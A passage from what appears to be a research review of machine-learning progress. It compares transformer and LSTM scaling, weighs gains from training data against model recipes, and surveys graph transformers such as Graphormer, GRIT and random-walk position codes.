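The compute of leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, by the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use. Even if nobody had improved the transformer during that time, its gain over an LSTM would have kept growing, because the gain increases with compute. With the exponents above, it would have risen by a factor of about 1.7 a year, or 28-fold in six years. The gain over an earlier transformer of the same design would have been zero.

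An analysis like Ho and colleagues' can easily make this look like a stream of new inventions. Compute grew over time, and their formula attributed to time whatever compute at a fixed exponent could not explain. There were real inventions in those years, but part of the apparent invention was probably one old invention becoming more valuable.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to show how much the gain depends on scale. In that version, the gain between 2017 and 2025 was 21,400-fold. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations throughout, the gain would have been only 155-fold, and nearly all of that would still have come from replacing the LSTM.

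### Later changes that may also grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found nearly equal exponents for the old and new transformers, but only for the components they tested. Mixture-of-experts layers may be an exception. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of these layers over ordinary transformers increases with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Both estimates are well above the constant twofold gain in the decomposition, so the share of later changes could be larger than 12%.

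Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found smaller effects of the same kind. One change rescales each token's vector between blocks of layers and adds back an early version of it. At 10²⁰ operations, this reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.25 compared with a standard transformer. A training method that starts with a shallow network and adds layers partway through reduced it by a factor of 1.55. They tuned each design separately, which makes it less likely that a badly trained baseline produced the difference.

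They also tested their extrapolation by training a model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the largest compute in the fit, and it landed on the predicted curve. Its advantage was 1.8-fold, and they project 2.7-fold at 10²⁵ operations. This advantage grows by about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 140%. So developers can still improve the exponent without abandoning the transformer, but these improvements are much smaller than the gain from replacing the LSTM.

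### How reliable is the gap?

Extrapolation is the weakest part of the 3,360-fold figure. The largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ operations, but Gundlach and colleagues extended the curve to a budget five orders of magnitude larger. Epoch AI's newsletter calls this extrapolating "heroically". Over that range, a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss measured at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The first version of their paper put it at 6,930-fold, about twice the present figure. The total is best read as a range from hundreds to tens of thousands. The finding that most of the gain comes from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction held in all of their checks.

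Another possible problem is that the LSTM had only one layer. Gundlach and colleagues repeated the experiment with two layers and got worse results at every size and a lower exponent. This answers the objection for small models, but it doesn't show that one layer would still be best with a hundred thousand times the compute, as the extrapolation assumes.

The training settings may also have held the LSTM back. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They concede that a better search for settings might narrow the gap. They also passed the LSTM's error signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, although the training sequences were 128 tokens long. But 128 tokens is very short, and transformers are thought to gain most on long texts. Chen and colleagues, citing Kaplan's work, attribute the transformer's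 better scaling to its use of long contexts. The comparison could therefore overstate or understate the transformer's advantage.

Some independent evidence supports a real difference in exponents. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol, which found that transformers also scaled better than LSTMs on speech. And the widening from 7.9-fold to 29-fold was measured, not extrapolated. The old LSTM very probably did scale worse, though exactly how much worse at large sizes is unknown.

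All these figures measure arithmetic operations, not time, so they leave out the transformer's other major advantage, which is that chips can carry out its training in parallel. The practical gain for a developer in 2017 was therefore larger than the compute-equivalent gain.

### A modern recurrent rival

Gundlach and colleagues deliberately left out recurrent designs from after 2018. The most relevant is xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM that keeps much of the transformer's layout but replaces attention with recurrent layers. These layers alternate with feed-forward layers and can be trained in parallel.

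*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared xLSTM with a transformer built like Meta's Llama 2. It covered 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and compute budgets of up to 8.5 × 10²² operations. This range includes the budget for which Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate. xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget tested.

The exponents were almost the same at the usual ratio of data to model size, 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. (These fits leave out the irreducible loss, so they can't be compared with the 0.067 and 0.093 above.) The transformer's exponent was slightly higher at every ratio measured for both, so it might eventually catch up. But the difference is worth only about 5% to 16% in compute for each tenfold increase, compared with 140% against the old LSTM, which means the transformer doesn't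 have the same large and growing lead over a modern recurrent network.

xLSTM's lead seems to come from cheaper layers. When each design had the best size for its budget, models of equal size had about the same loss whichever design they used. Recurrent layers need less compute than attention on long texts, so the same budget pays for a larger xLSTM. Its lead also grew with the length of the training texts, which the researchers varied from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens.

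The test somewhat favoured xLSTM. Both designs used a training recipe derived from an earlier xLSTM model, and some of the researchers work at NXAI, the company behind xLSTM. The transformer had no mixture-of-experts layers. These factors could explain a small lead for xLSTM, but they could hardly explain why a gap of several hundred times disappeared.

Danieli and colleagues at Apple went back to designs much closer to the original LSTM. Their method guesses the states for all tokens at once and then corrects the guesses together, instead of calculating the states in order. Three rounds of correction were enough, and training steps ran up to 665 times faster than with the simple sequential method. They had to simplify the matrices inside the recurrent layers to make the computation practical. With 7 billion parameters, the adapted networks had a prediction error comparable to that of similarly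 sized transformers.

Recurrence itself is therefore unlikely to explain why the old LSTM scaled so badly. Gundlach and colleagues compared a single recurrent layer with a transformer that has many layers, feed-forward networks between them, and attention. Their 352-fold gain reflects all of these differences together, and xLSTM adopted most of them but not attention. A cleaner test would add these features to an LSTM one at a time and measure the scaling exponent after each step.

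Models with equal loss might still differ in ability, and Beck and colleagues tested their models only on predicting text. A transformer can look back at any earlier token in its input, whereas a recurrent network has only what its fixed-size state has kept. That state may have lost a name or number from thousands of tokens earlier, which would barely affect the average loss if few predictions depended on it.

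## Model design against training data, 2019 to 2025

The LSTM comparison used the same web text for every model, so better data could not explain any of the gain. In practice, between 2019 and 2025 developers kept the transformer, adjusted its details and repeatedly replaced its training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and Jerry Han measured how much each kind of change helped.

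### Crossing recipes with datasets

For each year, Patel and Han chose a public model recipe and a public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. All are transformers, but they differ in their optimisers, position encodings, initial parameters and methods of rescaling vectors between layers.

The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is a far larger selection from scrapes of the whole web. It keeps only text that a trained classifier predicted would improve a model's performance.

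Patel and Han then trained models using old recipes on new data, new recipes on old data, and combinations in between, with up to 10¹⁹ operations per model.

They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Comparing prediction error would have been unfair, because a model is better at predicting text that resembles its training data. They then calculated how much less compute the newer recipes and datasets needed to reach the same score.

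At 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain over six years, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Architecture can account for only part of the 3.7-fold gain, since a recipe also includes the optimiser and the training settings.

### Forty-four-fold or fifteen-fold?

Patel and Han also found that the gains from better recipes and better data are mostly independent, so a new recipe helps about as much on old data as on new. Their evidence comes from one training run for each combination of recipe and dataset, at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations. A formula that adds one number for the recipe and one for the dataset explains 88% of the variance in the scores.

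If the gains were independent, they should multiply to a joint gain of about 44-fold over six years. But the measured joint gain is 1.57-fold a year, or only 15-fold over the same period. The uncertainty interval, 1.49 to 1.65 a year, compounds to between 11-fold and 20-fold, so noise can hardly explain the difference.

The table shows what the figures imply if each of the single gains starts from the 2019 recipe on 2019 data.

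| | 2019 data | 2025 data |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 recipe | 1× | 12× |
| 2025 recipe | 3.7× | 15× (44× if independent) |

On this reading, the new recipe gives a 3.7-fold gain on the old data but only 1.25-fold on the new data. The new data gives a 12-fold gain with the old recipe and 4-fold with the new one. The gains from the recipe and the data would then partly overlap.

The 88% doesn't rule this out, because an additive formula can fit well overall and still miss a large shortfall in the combination that matters most. Independent gains would add up on a log scale. On that scale, an additive formula fitted to the four values in the table explains 94% of their variance, even though two thirds of the expected joint gain is missing. Most of the variance comes from the large gap between the 2019 pair and the other three combinations, which the formula captures well.

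The shortfall also makes the split between data and recipe depend on which changes first. On a log scale, data accounts for 92% of the 15-fold gain if it changes first and 52% if the recipe does, so data contributes more in either case.

Another possible explanation is that the recipe and the data really do affect scores independently. Suppose a new recipe adds 2 points to the score, new data adds 4, and ten times the compute also adds 4. The recipe is then equivalent to a 3.2-fold increase in compute and the data to a 10-fold increase, so together they should give 32-fold. But if the newest combination improves by 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, it also loses more points when its compute is cut, and it reaches the old score with only 16 times less compute. Independent effects on scores turn into compute gains that multiply only if every combination improves with compute at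 the same rate.

Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall. The separate gains between their LSTM and their modern transformer multiply to 21.7-fold, but they measured a joint gain of 7.9-fold.

### Small models and easy questions

The experiment may exaggerate the value of better data for today's largest models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity, so its developers have to choose its training text carefully, while a large model can learn from the good parts of a great deal of mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers would have to repeat it dozens of times to train a large model, which works worse than using a bigger dataset of lower average quality. This is a serious problem for leading models because developers train them on far more data than the Chinchilla balance recommends, up to 100 times more by Patel and Han's account.

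The choice of data still matters a good deal in larger models. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, cites a comparison by Nvidia of models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens with roughly 5,000 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs. Models trained on Nvidia's dataset, Nemotron-CC, scored on average 3 points higher than models trained on one recent, heavily filtered dataset and 7 points higher than models trained on another.

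Allen-Zhu tested a change in architecture at the same size by adding "Canon layers", which give each token a learned mixture of its own vector and those of the three tokens before it. They raised the average score on 13 benchmarks by 0.8 points, and the model reached the standard transformer's best score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about 30% fewer tokens. The choice between datasets made a larger difference here, although the two benchmark averages are not identical and Canon layers are only one possible change.

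The type of test also favours data over architecture. A dataset filtered for educational text or benchmark performance will naturally help with multiple-choice questions about knowledge and common sense. Architecture may matter more for skills that such questions barely test. Allen-Zhu trained models with linear attention that matched or beat transformers on standard benchmarks but could not reliably recall a birth year from a few short statements mixed with 500 unrelated tokens. On a test like OLMES, the two designs might look equally good.

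### Changes that pay off only in large runs

The most important caveat is Patel and Han's view that the main value of better recipes may lie in making large training runs possible at all, which a compute-equivalent gain in a small model can't show. They draw on the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) that architecture research exists mainly to remove obstacles to further scaling.

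One of Millidge's examples is QK-norm, which keeps the query and key vectors in attention from growing too long. Without it, attention scores in a large model can become so extreme that the softmax puts nearly all the weight on a few tokens and training becomes unstable. This rarely happens in small models, so QK-norm hardly improves their loss. Another example is mixture-of-experts layers, which Millidge estimates have extended the practical size of models by about two orders of magnitude. OLMo 2 has no such layers, so the 3.7-fold gain does not include their contribution.

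Other experiments have tested whether changes to the transformer still help outside the papers that introduced them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt many modifications in one codebase, using a baseline of 223 million parameters. Most gave no meaningful improvement. The successful ones tended to be small changes, such as a different non-linear function, or designs that used more parameters or ran more slowly. Several other successful modifications had originated in the same codebase, which suggests that implementation details mattered. Coding errors probably don't explain the failures, since the inventors of six techniques checked the code and confirmed that it was correct.

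*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs by training more than 100 models, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and found that the best design changed with scale. The plain transformer was not always the best at a given size, but it improved fastest as compute grew. The prediction error of Performer, an early design with linear attention, fell by 2.7% between two model sizes, while the plain transformer's fell by 8.4%, so a test on small models alone would have missed much of the difference.

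Newer modifications have followed the same pattern. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 modifications with a standard transformer of 1.2 billion parameters. Only two gave gains that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, and one of those two failed to train at 3 billion parameters. The best modification raised the average score by 0.9 percentage points.

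These results help explain why six years of recipes brought only a modest gain, but they are weaker evidence against the modifications than they seem. Both Narang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, which put any modification that needed different settings at a disadvantage. QK-norm, which Millidge considers vital at scale, added only 0.5 points in Zhao and colleagues' test and did not pass the correction. Hyperconnections, which give the model several parallel streams of vectors between layers, lowered the score by 2 points and failed to train at 3 billion parameters, though Millidge describes them as highly effective in practice. Tests with a fixed recipe at 1 to 3 billion parameters can't show whether the idea is bad or the settings were wrong for it.

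### Two broader accounts

Millidge had argued in August 2025, a year before Patel and Han's experiment, that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this the best case for that position. Millidge's evidence includes the move from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic (model-written) text, aimed at the tasks developers care about. Data companies also earn a great deal from AI developers, and Surge AI alone had revenue of more than $1 billion. This revenue shows that developers value the data, but it doesn't measure how much compute the data saves them.

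An Epoch AI author's best guess is that software progress as a whole, including better data and post-training, cuts the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese open model. The two models' designs differ in several ways, but hardly enough to explain a drop that large.

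Patel and Han's experiment can't explain it either. Their joint gain of 1.57-fold a year is below Epoch AI's range of 2-fold to 50-fold. They used only public recipes and datasets, did no post-training and did not investigate synthetic data, which could be a large omission. In one early case that Epoch AI cites, a small model trained to imitate a larger one kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

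The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes attempted a fuller estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he revised in February 2026. He estimates that changes to the core learning method since 2018, including architecture and optimisers, have brought less than a tenfold gain. He attributes a factor of 2 or 3 to mixture-of-experts layers, less than 1.5 to the newer components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps 2 to everything they left out. He puts methods that make long inputs practical in a separate category because he cannot measure their value well.

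Byrnes checked this account against nanochat, a small open-source language model by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73, a reduction of about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests this split:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
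| Better learning method | 5× | 25% |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |
| Total | 600× | 100% |

The hardware figure follows from Epoch AI's estimate that computing power per dollar rises by 30% a year. The other three are guesses that Byrnes chose to account for the remaining factor of 100, and many other splits would fit equally well. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, offers the table only as a check that his story is plausible. Patel and Han's experiment is much stronger evidence because they changed the data and the recipe separately.

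One reader of Byrnes's essay objected that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested many recent techniques, and estimated that a new optimiser called Muon gives a twofold gain by itself. The same reader pointed to Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense benchmark with about a tenth of the compute. The reader took this as a sign of better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Gopher differed from the other models in both data and method, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

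Another objection was that better data often comes from better algorithms. UltraFineWeb depends on a trained classifier, and synthetic text depends on the model that writes it. This is a fair criticism of the word "algorithmic", but it matters little to the dispute about transformers, since neither technique requires changing the network's layers.

### Why the LSTM comparison credits architecture

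The two experiments cover different periods. GPT-2 already used a transformer in 2019, when Patel and Han's comparison begins, so the comparison excludes the switch from the LSTM, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be by far the largest gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 at around 10¹⁹ operations, which is also Patel and Han's largest budget. If the comparison had started with an LSTM, the gain from architecture might well have been larger than the 12-fold gain from data.

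The studies also use different measures. Gundlach and colleagues, like Ho and colleagues before them, measured prediction error on text. Better training data improves this much less than it improves question answering, unless the data resembles the test text. Patel and Han's measure can capture the benefit of better data, but scores also rise when the data resembles the benchmarks.

The result gives some support to the view that transformers are enough. Models kept improving substantially while the basic design stayed the same, so the design had not been the main limit at this scale. But the experiment compared transformers only with other transformers, so it doesn't show how much might be gained from a successor as different from the transformer as the transformer was from the LSTM.

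Progress also seems to have sped up since the period Patel and Han studied. OpenAI has published the prediction error of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error fell about seven times faster from early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs, better data and new designs could all have contributed, but the trend alone doesn't show how much each did.

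Dependence on data could eventually become a problem for the transformer. Patel and Han note that the internet has limited text and that repeated filtering can improve it only so far. If synthetic data proved a poor substitute, pre-training would lose its main source of progress, and a design that learned more from each token would become much more valuable. They say they have no particular reason to expect synthetic data to fall short, but they did not test whether it would.

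## Learning from graphs: how far a transformer must be changed

Text comes without marked links between words, so a language model has to learn which words depend on each other. In a molecule or a road network, the links are part of the data, and message-passing neural networks build them into every layer. Comparing transformers with these networks on graph data therefore tests whether a general design can match a specialised one, and how much of the specialised structure it has to adopt to do so.

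### From neighbour-only attention to GRIT

Early graph transformers stayed close to message passing. Dwivedi and Bresson (2020), in *A Generalization of Transformer Networks to Graphs*, let each node attend only to its neighbours. They reasoned that full attention suits sentences, which are short and have no agreed set of links between words, but not graphs, which come with links and may have millions of nodes. They also gave each node a position code from the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix computed from the links. Nearby nodes get similar codes, much as nearby words do in text.

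Full attention did far worse than neighbour-only attention in these tests. On CLUSTER, a task that involves sorting nodes into six communities, neighbour-only attention got 73% right and full attention 27%. The full-attention model also scored only 27% on its own training graphs, so it had failed to find the structure rather than memorised those graphs, even though the position codes contained information about the structure. On ZINC, a set of 12,000 molecules, the average error was 0.226 with neighbour-only attention and 0.598 with full attention. That comparison is less fair because the full-attention model also received no information about bond types.

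Graphormer, introduced in *Do Transformers Really Perform Bad for Graph Representation?* (Ying, Cai and colleagues, 2021), made full attention work by adding three pieces of information to a standard transformer. Each node gets a learned vector for its degree, the number of links it has. For each pair of nodes, the model adds a learned number to their attention score based on the length of the shortest path between them. In the chain A–B–C, for example, the pair A–C gets the number for distance two. The model also adjusts the score based on the links along that path, such as single or double bonds. Training can make the numbers for long distances very negative, which brings the model close to message passing, or it can leave distant nodes with a lot of influence.

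Ying and colleagues measured how much each addition helped on 3.8 million molecules. A transformer given the atoms but not the links between them had an error of 0.228. Adding path lengths alone reduced the error to 0.143, and using all three additions reduced it to 0.130. With longer training, Graphormer reached 0.123, compared with 0.140 for the best message-passing network. A Graphormer with 12.5 million parameters also beat a message-passing network with 25.5 million, so size doesn't explain the difference.

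Ma, Pal and colleagues (2025) write in *Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners* that later designs moved further from the standard transformer. TokenGT was an exception. It kept standard layers and turned each link into its own token, so the chain A–B–C becomes five tokens. GraphGPS runs message passing alongside attention in every layer. Arroyo and colleagues point out that the compute it needs can stay proportional to the number of nodes and links, but only with a kind of attention that uses less compute. GRIT has no message passing, but it replaces the query-key product with a small network and updates a vector for every pair of nodes from layer to layer.

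The table gives their errors on ZINC and on PCQM4Mv2, a revised version of the large molecular dataset.

| Design | Main addition | ZINC | PCQM4Mv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwivedi and Bresson | Attention to neighbours only, Laplacian codes | 0.226 | – |
| Graphormer | Path lengths in the attention scores | 0.122 | 0.0864 |
| TokenGT | Links as tokens | – | 0.0910 |
| GraphGPS | Message passing alongside attention | 0.070 | 0.0858 |
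| GRIT | Small network in place of the dot product | 0.059 | 0.0859 |
| Ma and colleagues | Three small changes, described below | 0.057 | 0.0856 |

Graphormer's error is twice GRIT's on ZINC, which has 12,000 molecules, but the two models' errors are within 1% of each other on PCQM4Mv2, which has 3.7 million. The comparison is loose because the models predict different properties on the two datasets, and Graphormer had about three times as many parameters as GRIT on PCQM4Mv2. But the results fit the view that elaborate built-in structure mostly reduces the number of training examples a model needs, and that its advantage shrinks when examples are plentiful.

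### The Weisfeiler–Leman test

Researchers usually compare graph networks by which graphs they can tell apart. The standard reference point is the Weisfeiler–Leman test, which dates from 1968. All nodes in the two graphs being compared start with the same colour, unless the data already distinguishes them. In each round, every node gets a new colour based on its old colour and its neighbours' colours, including repeats. If one graph ends up with more nodes of some colour than the other, the graphs are different. If the totals always match, the test is inconclusive.

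The test separates the chain A–B–C from a triangle in one round, because the ends of the chain have one neighbour and every node of the triangle has two. It cannot tell a ring of six nodes from a pair of separate triangles. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours, so all the nodes have the same colour in every round. A message-passing network without position codes cannot tell these graphs apart either, since it works from the same information. Stronger versions of the test colour groups of nodes instead of single nodes, which takes much more computation.

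Another version adds distances, and it suits transformers better because it lets every node draw on every other:

new colour of v = hash{(d(v,w), colour of w) for every node w}

Here d(v,w) is the distance between nodes v and w, and the hash gives each distinct collection its own colour. Each node in the ring of six has other nodes at distances 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. For a node in either triangle, two nodes are at distance 1 and the other three are unreachable. The two graphs therefore get different colours in the first round.

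### How normalisation can erase a count

All these tests count repeats, and Ma and colleagues argue that plain transformers are bad at this. Suppose one node has the neighbours {a,b} and another has {a,a,b,b}. If a is the vector (1,0) and b is (0,1), the first node's neighbours add up to (1,1) and the second's to (2,2). These sums point in the same direction, so only their lengths show that the second node has twice as many neighbours.

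Transformers normalise each token's vector between steps to control its length. A common method divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is 1 for (1,1) and 2 for (2,2). Both vectors become (1,1), so any count stored in the vector's length is lost. Ma and colleagues consider this a smaller problem in language than in graphs, where the number of neighbours helps define the structure.

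Simply removing the normalisation can make training unstable, partly because standard attention favours vectors with large magnitudes. For example, if vectors have a single entry, a query of 1 scores 1 with a key of 1 but 3 with a key of 3, even though the first key matches it exactly.

Ma and colleagues therefore base the attention score on the distance between query and key. Apart from the usual division by √d, the score is

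−½‖q − k‖² = q·k − ½q·q − ½k·k

The term ½q·q is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it. This leaves the ordinary dot product minus ½k·k, a penalty on long keys that existing attention software can handle. In the example, the scores become 0.5 for the matching key and −1.5 for the longer one.

The second change is an adaptive form of normalisation. After dividing a vector x by its root mean square, the layer multiplies it by the root mean square of αx + β, where α and β are learned. Training starts with α = 0 and β = 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the layer performs ordinary normalisation. If training moves α to 1 and β to 0, the multiplier becomes the root mean square of x, which undoes the division. The vector (2,2), for example, is divided by 2 to give (1,1), then multiplied by 2 to give (2,2) again. The model can therefore keep the count where it is useful.

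The third change is a small network that processes the position codes before attention uses them. It first expands each number in a code into sines and cosines of increasing frequency. Neural networks tend to learn coarse patterns first and overlook small differences between inputs, so the expansion makes those differences larger.

### Random walks as position codes

The position codes themselves come from GRIT and describe a random walk, in which a walker at each step follows one of the current node's links at random. Let A be the table of links, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, and let D be a diagonal table of the nodes' degrees. Then

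M = D⁻¹A

divides each row of A by the node's degree, which gives the probability of moving from one node to another in one step. M² gives the probabilities for two steps, M³ for three, and so on. The code for a pair of nodes is the list of these probabilities, starting with zero steps.

In the chain A–B–C, a walker at A must move to B, and a walker at B moves to A or C with equal probability. The table compares some of the resulting codes with one from a triangle.

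| Pair | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, A to A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chain, A to B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chain, A to C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Triangle, A to C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With a third step, the codes also separate the ring of six from the two triangles. After three steps, a walker in a triangle is back at its starting point with probability 0.25, but a walker in the ring can't be, because it can return only after an even number of steps.

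### How well the nearly plain transformer does

Ma and colleagues tested their model on BREC, a set of 400 pairs of graphs that the basic Weisfeiler–Leman test can't separate. The model separated 234 pairs, compared with 218 for GRIT and 79 for Graphormer. A stronger version of the test, which in theory no model with such codes can surpass, separates 270. Without the sines and cosines, the new model separated only 218. The sines and cosines add no information about the graph, so the model without them had the information needed to separate the other 16 pairs but didn't learn to do it.

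Success on BREC is a poor guide to performance on real data. One specialised network, SSWL+, separated 248 pairs but had an error of 0.070 on ZINC, well above the new model's 0.057. The new model's lead over GRIT on ZINC is within the variation between training runs. It did better than GRIT on small images converted to graphs (78.6% against 76.5%) and equalled it on CLUSTER. In predicting the functions of peptides, it scored 0.696, below the 0.715 of DRew, a message-passing design.

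A version with five times as many parameters reduced the error on PCQM4Mv2 only slightly, from 0.0856 to 0.0840, and Stoll and colleagues cite errors as low as 0.0809 for other designs. The stronger argument for near-standard layers may be practical. On one dataset, the new model trained 29% faster than GRIT and used 14% less memory, without any special optimisation.

Very large graphs are still a problem for transformers. On a citation network of 169,343 papers, full attention would have to compute about 29 billion scores in every head of every layer. Ma and colleagues instead gave a transformer at most 100 nodes around each paper, and it classified 72.5% of the papers correctly. A simple message-passing network, whose layers need far less computation, got 71.7% using the whole graph.

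### Is it still plain?

The model is a graph transformer by this report's definition, because its designers supply the links between nodes. Ma and colleagues call it plain because its layers are nearly standard. That is reasonable up to a point, because any network that reasons about a graph has to receive the links somehow, just as a language model has to receive the order of the words.

But the ordinary algorithm that produces the random-walk codes does part of the computation of a message-passing network before the transformer starts. Multiplying the nodes' values by M gives each node the average of its neighbours' values, which is a simple round of message passing. Higher powers of M correspond to repeated rounds, up to 23 on ZINC.

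The codes also act in every attention layer, where they adjust the scores before the softmax, as in Graphormer, and multiply the attention weights after it. This multiplication is optional and is not one of the three advertised changes, but it requires modifying the standard attention software.

According to the appendix, Ma and colleagues also give the model each node's degree and the total number of nodes. Degree is a count that normalisation is supposed to erase, so the benchmark scores are not a clean test of their explanation. Their experiments with individual components give it some support, since both distance-based attention and adaptive normalisation reduced the error on ZINC. A better test would withhold the degree and check whether the two changes then helped more.

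### Leaving attention as it is

In November 2025, Stoll and colleagues showed that standard attention can count. Their Generalized-Distance Transformer puts all information about links into position codes and adjustments to the attention scores. They prove that, with suitable codes, it can separate the same graphs as the distance version of the Weisfeiler–Leman test. Given only which nodes are linked, it can separate only the graphs that the basic test can.

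The difficulty in the proof is that softmax weights add up to one, so attention calculates an average, and the average of {a,b} is the same as the average of {a,a,b,b} even before any normalisation. The design solves this by connecting an extra token, c, to every node. With equal attention scores, the two averages become (a + b + c)/3 and (2a + 2b + c)/5. Because c occurs only once, its share shrinks as the number of neighbours grows. The count now changes the vector's direction as well as its length, so dividing by the root mean square doesn't erase it. The changes that Ma and colleagues made may still help a model learn to count, but it can count without them.

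Experiments on BREC are consistent with the proof. Stoll and colleagues compared their model, which uses standard attention, with a variant of Graphormer that uses a special attention mechanism, and gave both the same position codes. With random-walk codes, each model separated 203 pairs of graphs. With Laplacian codes, their model separated 180 and the Graphormer variant 183.

The choice of position code matters far more on some tasks than on others. In one task, models trained on 16-node graphs had to find the bridges in 64-node graphs, which are the links whose removal would disconnect part of the graph. The model without extra codes scored 55 out of 100, the one with Laplacian codes 92, and the one with full random-walk codes 99. On molecules, the best codes reduced the error by only 3%. In recognising objects in images, the model with full random-walk codes scored 39.9, compared with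 43.1 for the one without extra codes, so supplying more structure doesn't always improve the result.

### Graphs as lists of tokens

A stricter test of a plain transformer is to give it a graph as an ordinary sequence. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues did this in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024), turning each graph into a list of nodes, a list of links and a question. They trained transformers with up to 60 million parameters from scratch and compared them with message-passing networks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on 1,000 and on 100,000 examples, with the best of three designs shown for the message-passing networks.

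| Task | Message passing, 1,000 | Message passing, 100,000 | Transformer, 1,000 | Transformer, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a node's links | 99.4 | 99.8 | 31.6 | 91.7 |
| Is there a cycle? | 99.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 98.0 |
| Is the graph connected? | 94.0 | 94.4 | 92.9 | 98.0 |
| Length of the shortest path | 66.8 | 72.6 | 57.4 | 97.1 |

Message passing did better on local tasks, such as counting a node's links, and needed few examples. The transformer did better on tasks that involve the whole graph, but only with plenty of data. The shortest-path result is the most striking, with a lead of more than 24 points. (One sentence in the paper gives the victory on this task to message passing, which contradicts the paper's own figures.)

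The connectivity result is weaker than it looks because another message-passing network scored 83.8% with either amount of data, which suggests that most of the graphs were connected and a model could do well by always answering yes. Message passing also does not guarantee success on local tasks. The other two designs counted links correctly in only 9.4% and 37.8% of cases after 100,000 examples, far behind the transformer.

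In a blog post with the same title, Sanford and Fatemi (2024) attribute these results to the difference between what a model can represent and what it learns from training. A hundred times more data barely improved the message-passing network on global tasks, so they suspect its design is the limit. The transformer's early failures look more like a problem of learning. A single layer is in theory enough to count a node's links, but after 1,000 examples the transformer got less than a third of the answers right.

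Theory also helps explain why transformers do well on connectivity. Suppose each node first collects the names of the nodes one link away. In each later layer, it adds the names collected by every node on its list, which doubles its reach to two links, then four, then eight. Ten layers can cover a path of about 500 links, whereas message passing needs about 500 rounds. The actual construction has to store less, because a node's vector is too small to hold a long list of names.

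Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer can solve connectivity with fairly small vectors and a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the graph's size. Their construction for shortest paths needs much larger vectors. If a conjecture about parallel computing is true, the number of layers for connectivity must grow at least this fast, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers would fail on large enough graphs if it had to answer in one pass. This limit would apply even though the proofs allow the feed-forward layers to compute any function, which real ones can't do.

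### From single tasks to general graph models

Earlier training on text may help a transformer with graphs. Sanford and colleagues also further trained T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on 1,000 graphs. It got 92.8% of the shortest paths right, compared with 57.4% for the small transformer. T5 was also far larger, so this comparison doesn't show how much the training on text helped. Without further training, PaLM 2, another language model, got at most 40.4% when graphs were described to it in words. Models have since improved so much that this figure is mainly of historical interest.

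A graph foundation model would be a single network that learns from many kinds of graphs and then handles new ones with little or no extra training. Stoll and colleagues report some steps toward one. After their model had learned to find bridges, it needed only ten examples to identify almost perfectly which nodes lie on a cycle. But the two tasks are closely related, because a node lies on a cycle exactly when at least one of its links is not a bridge.

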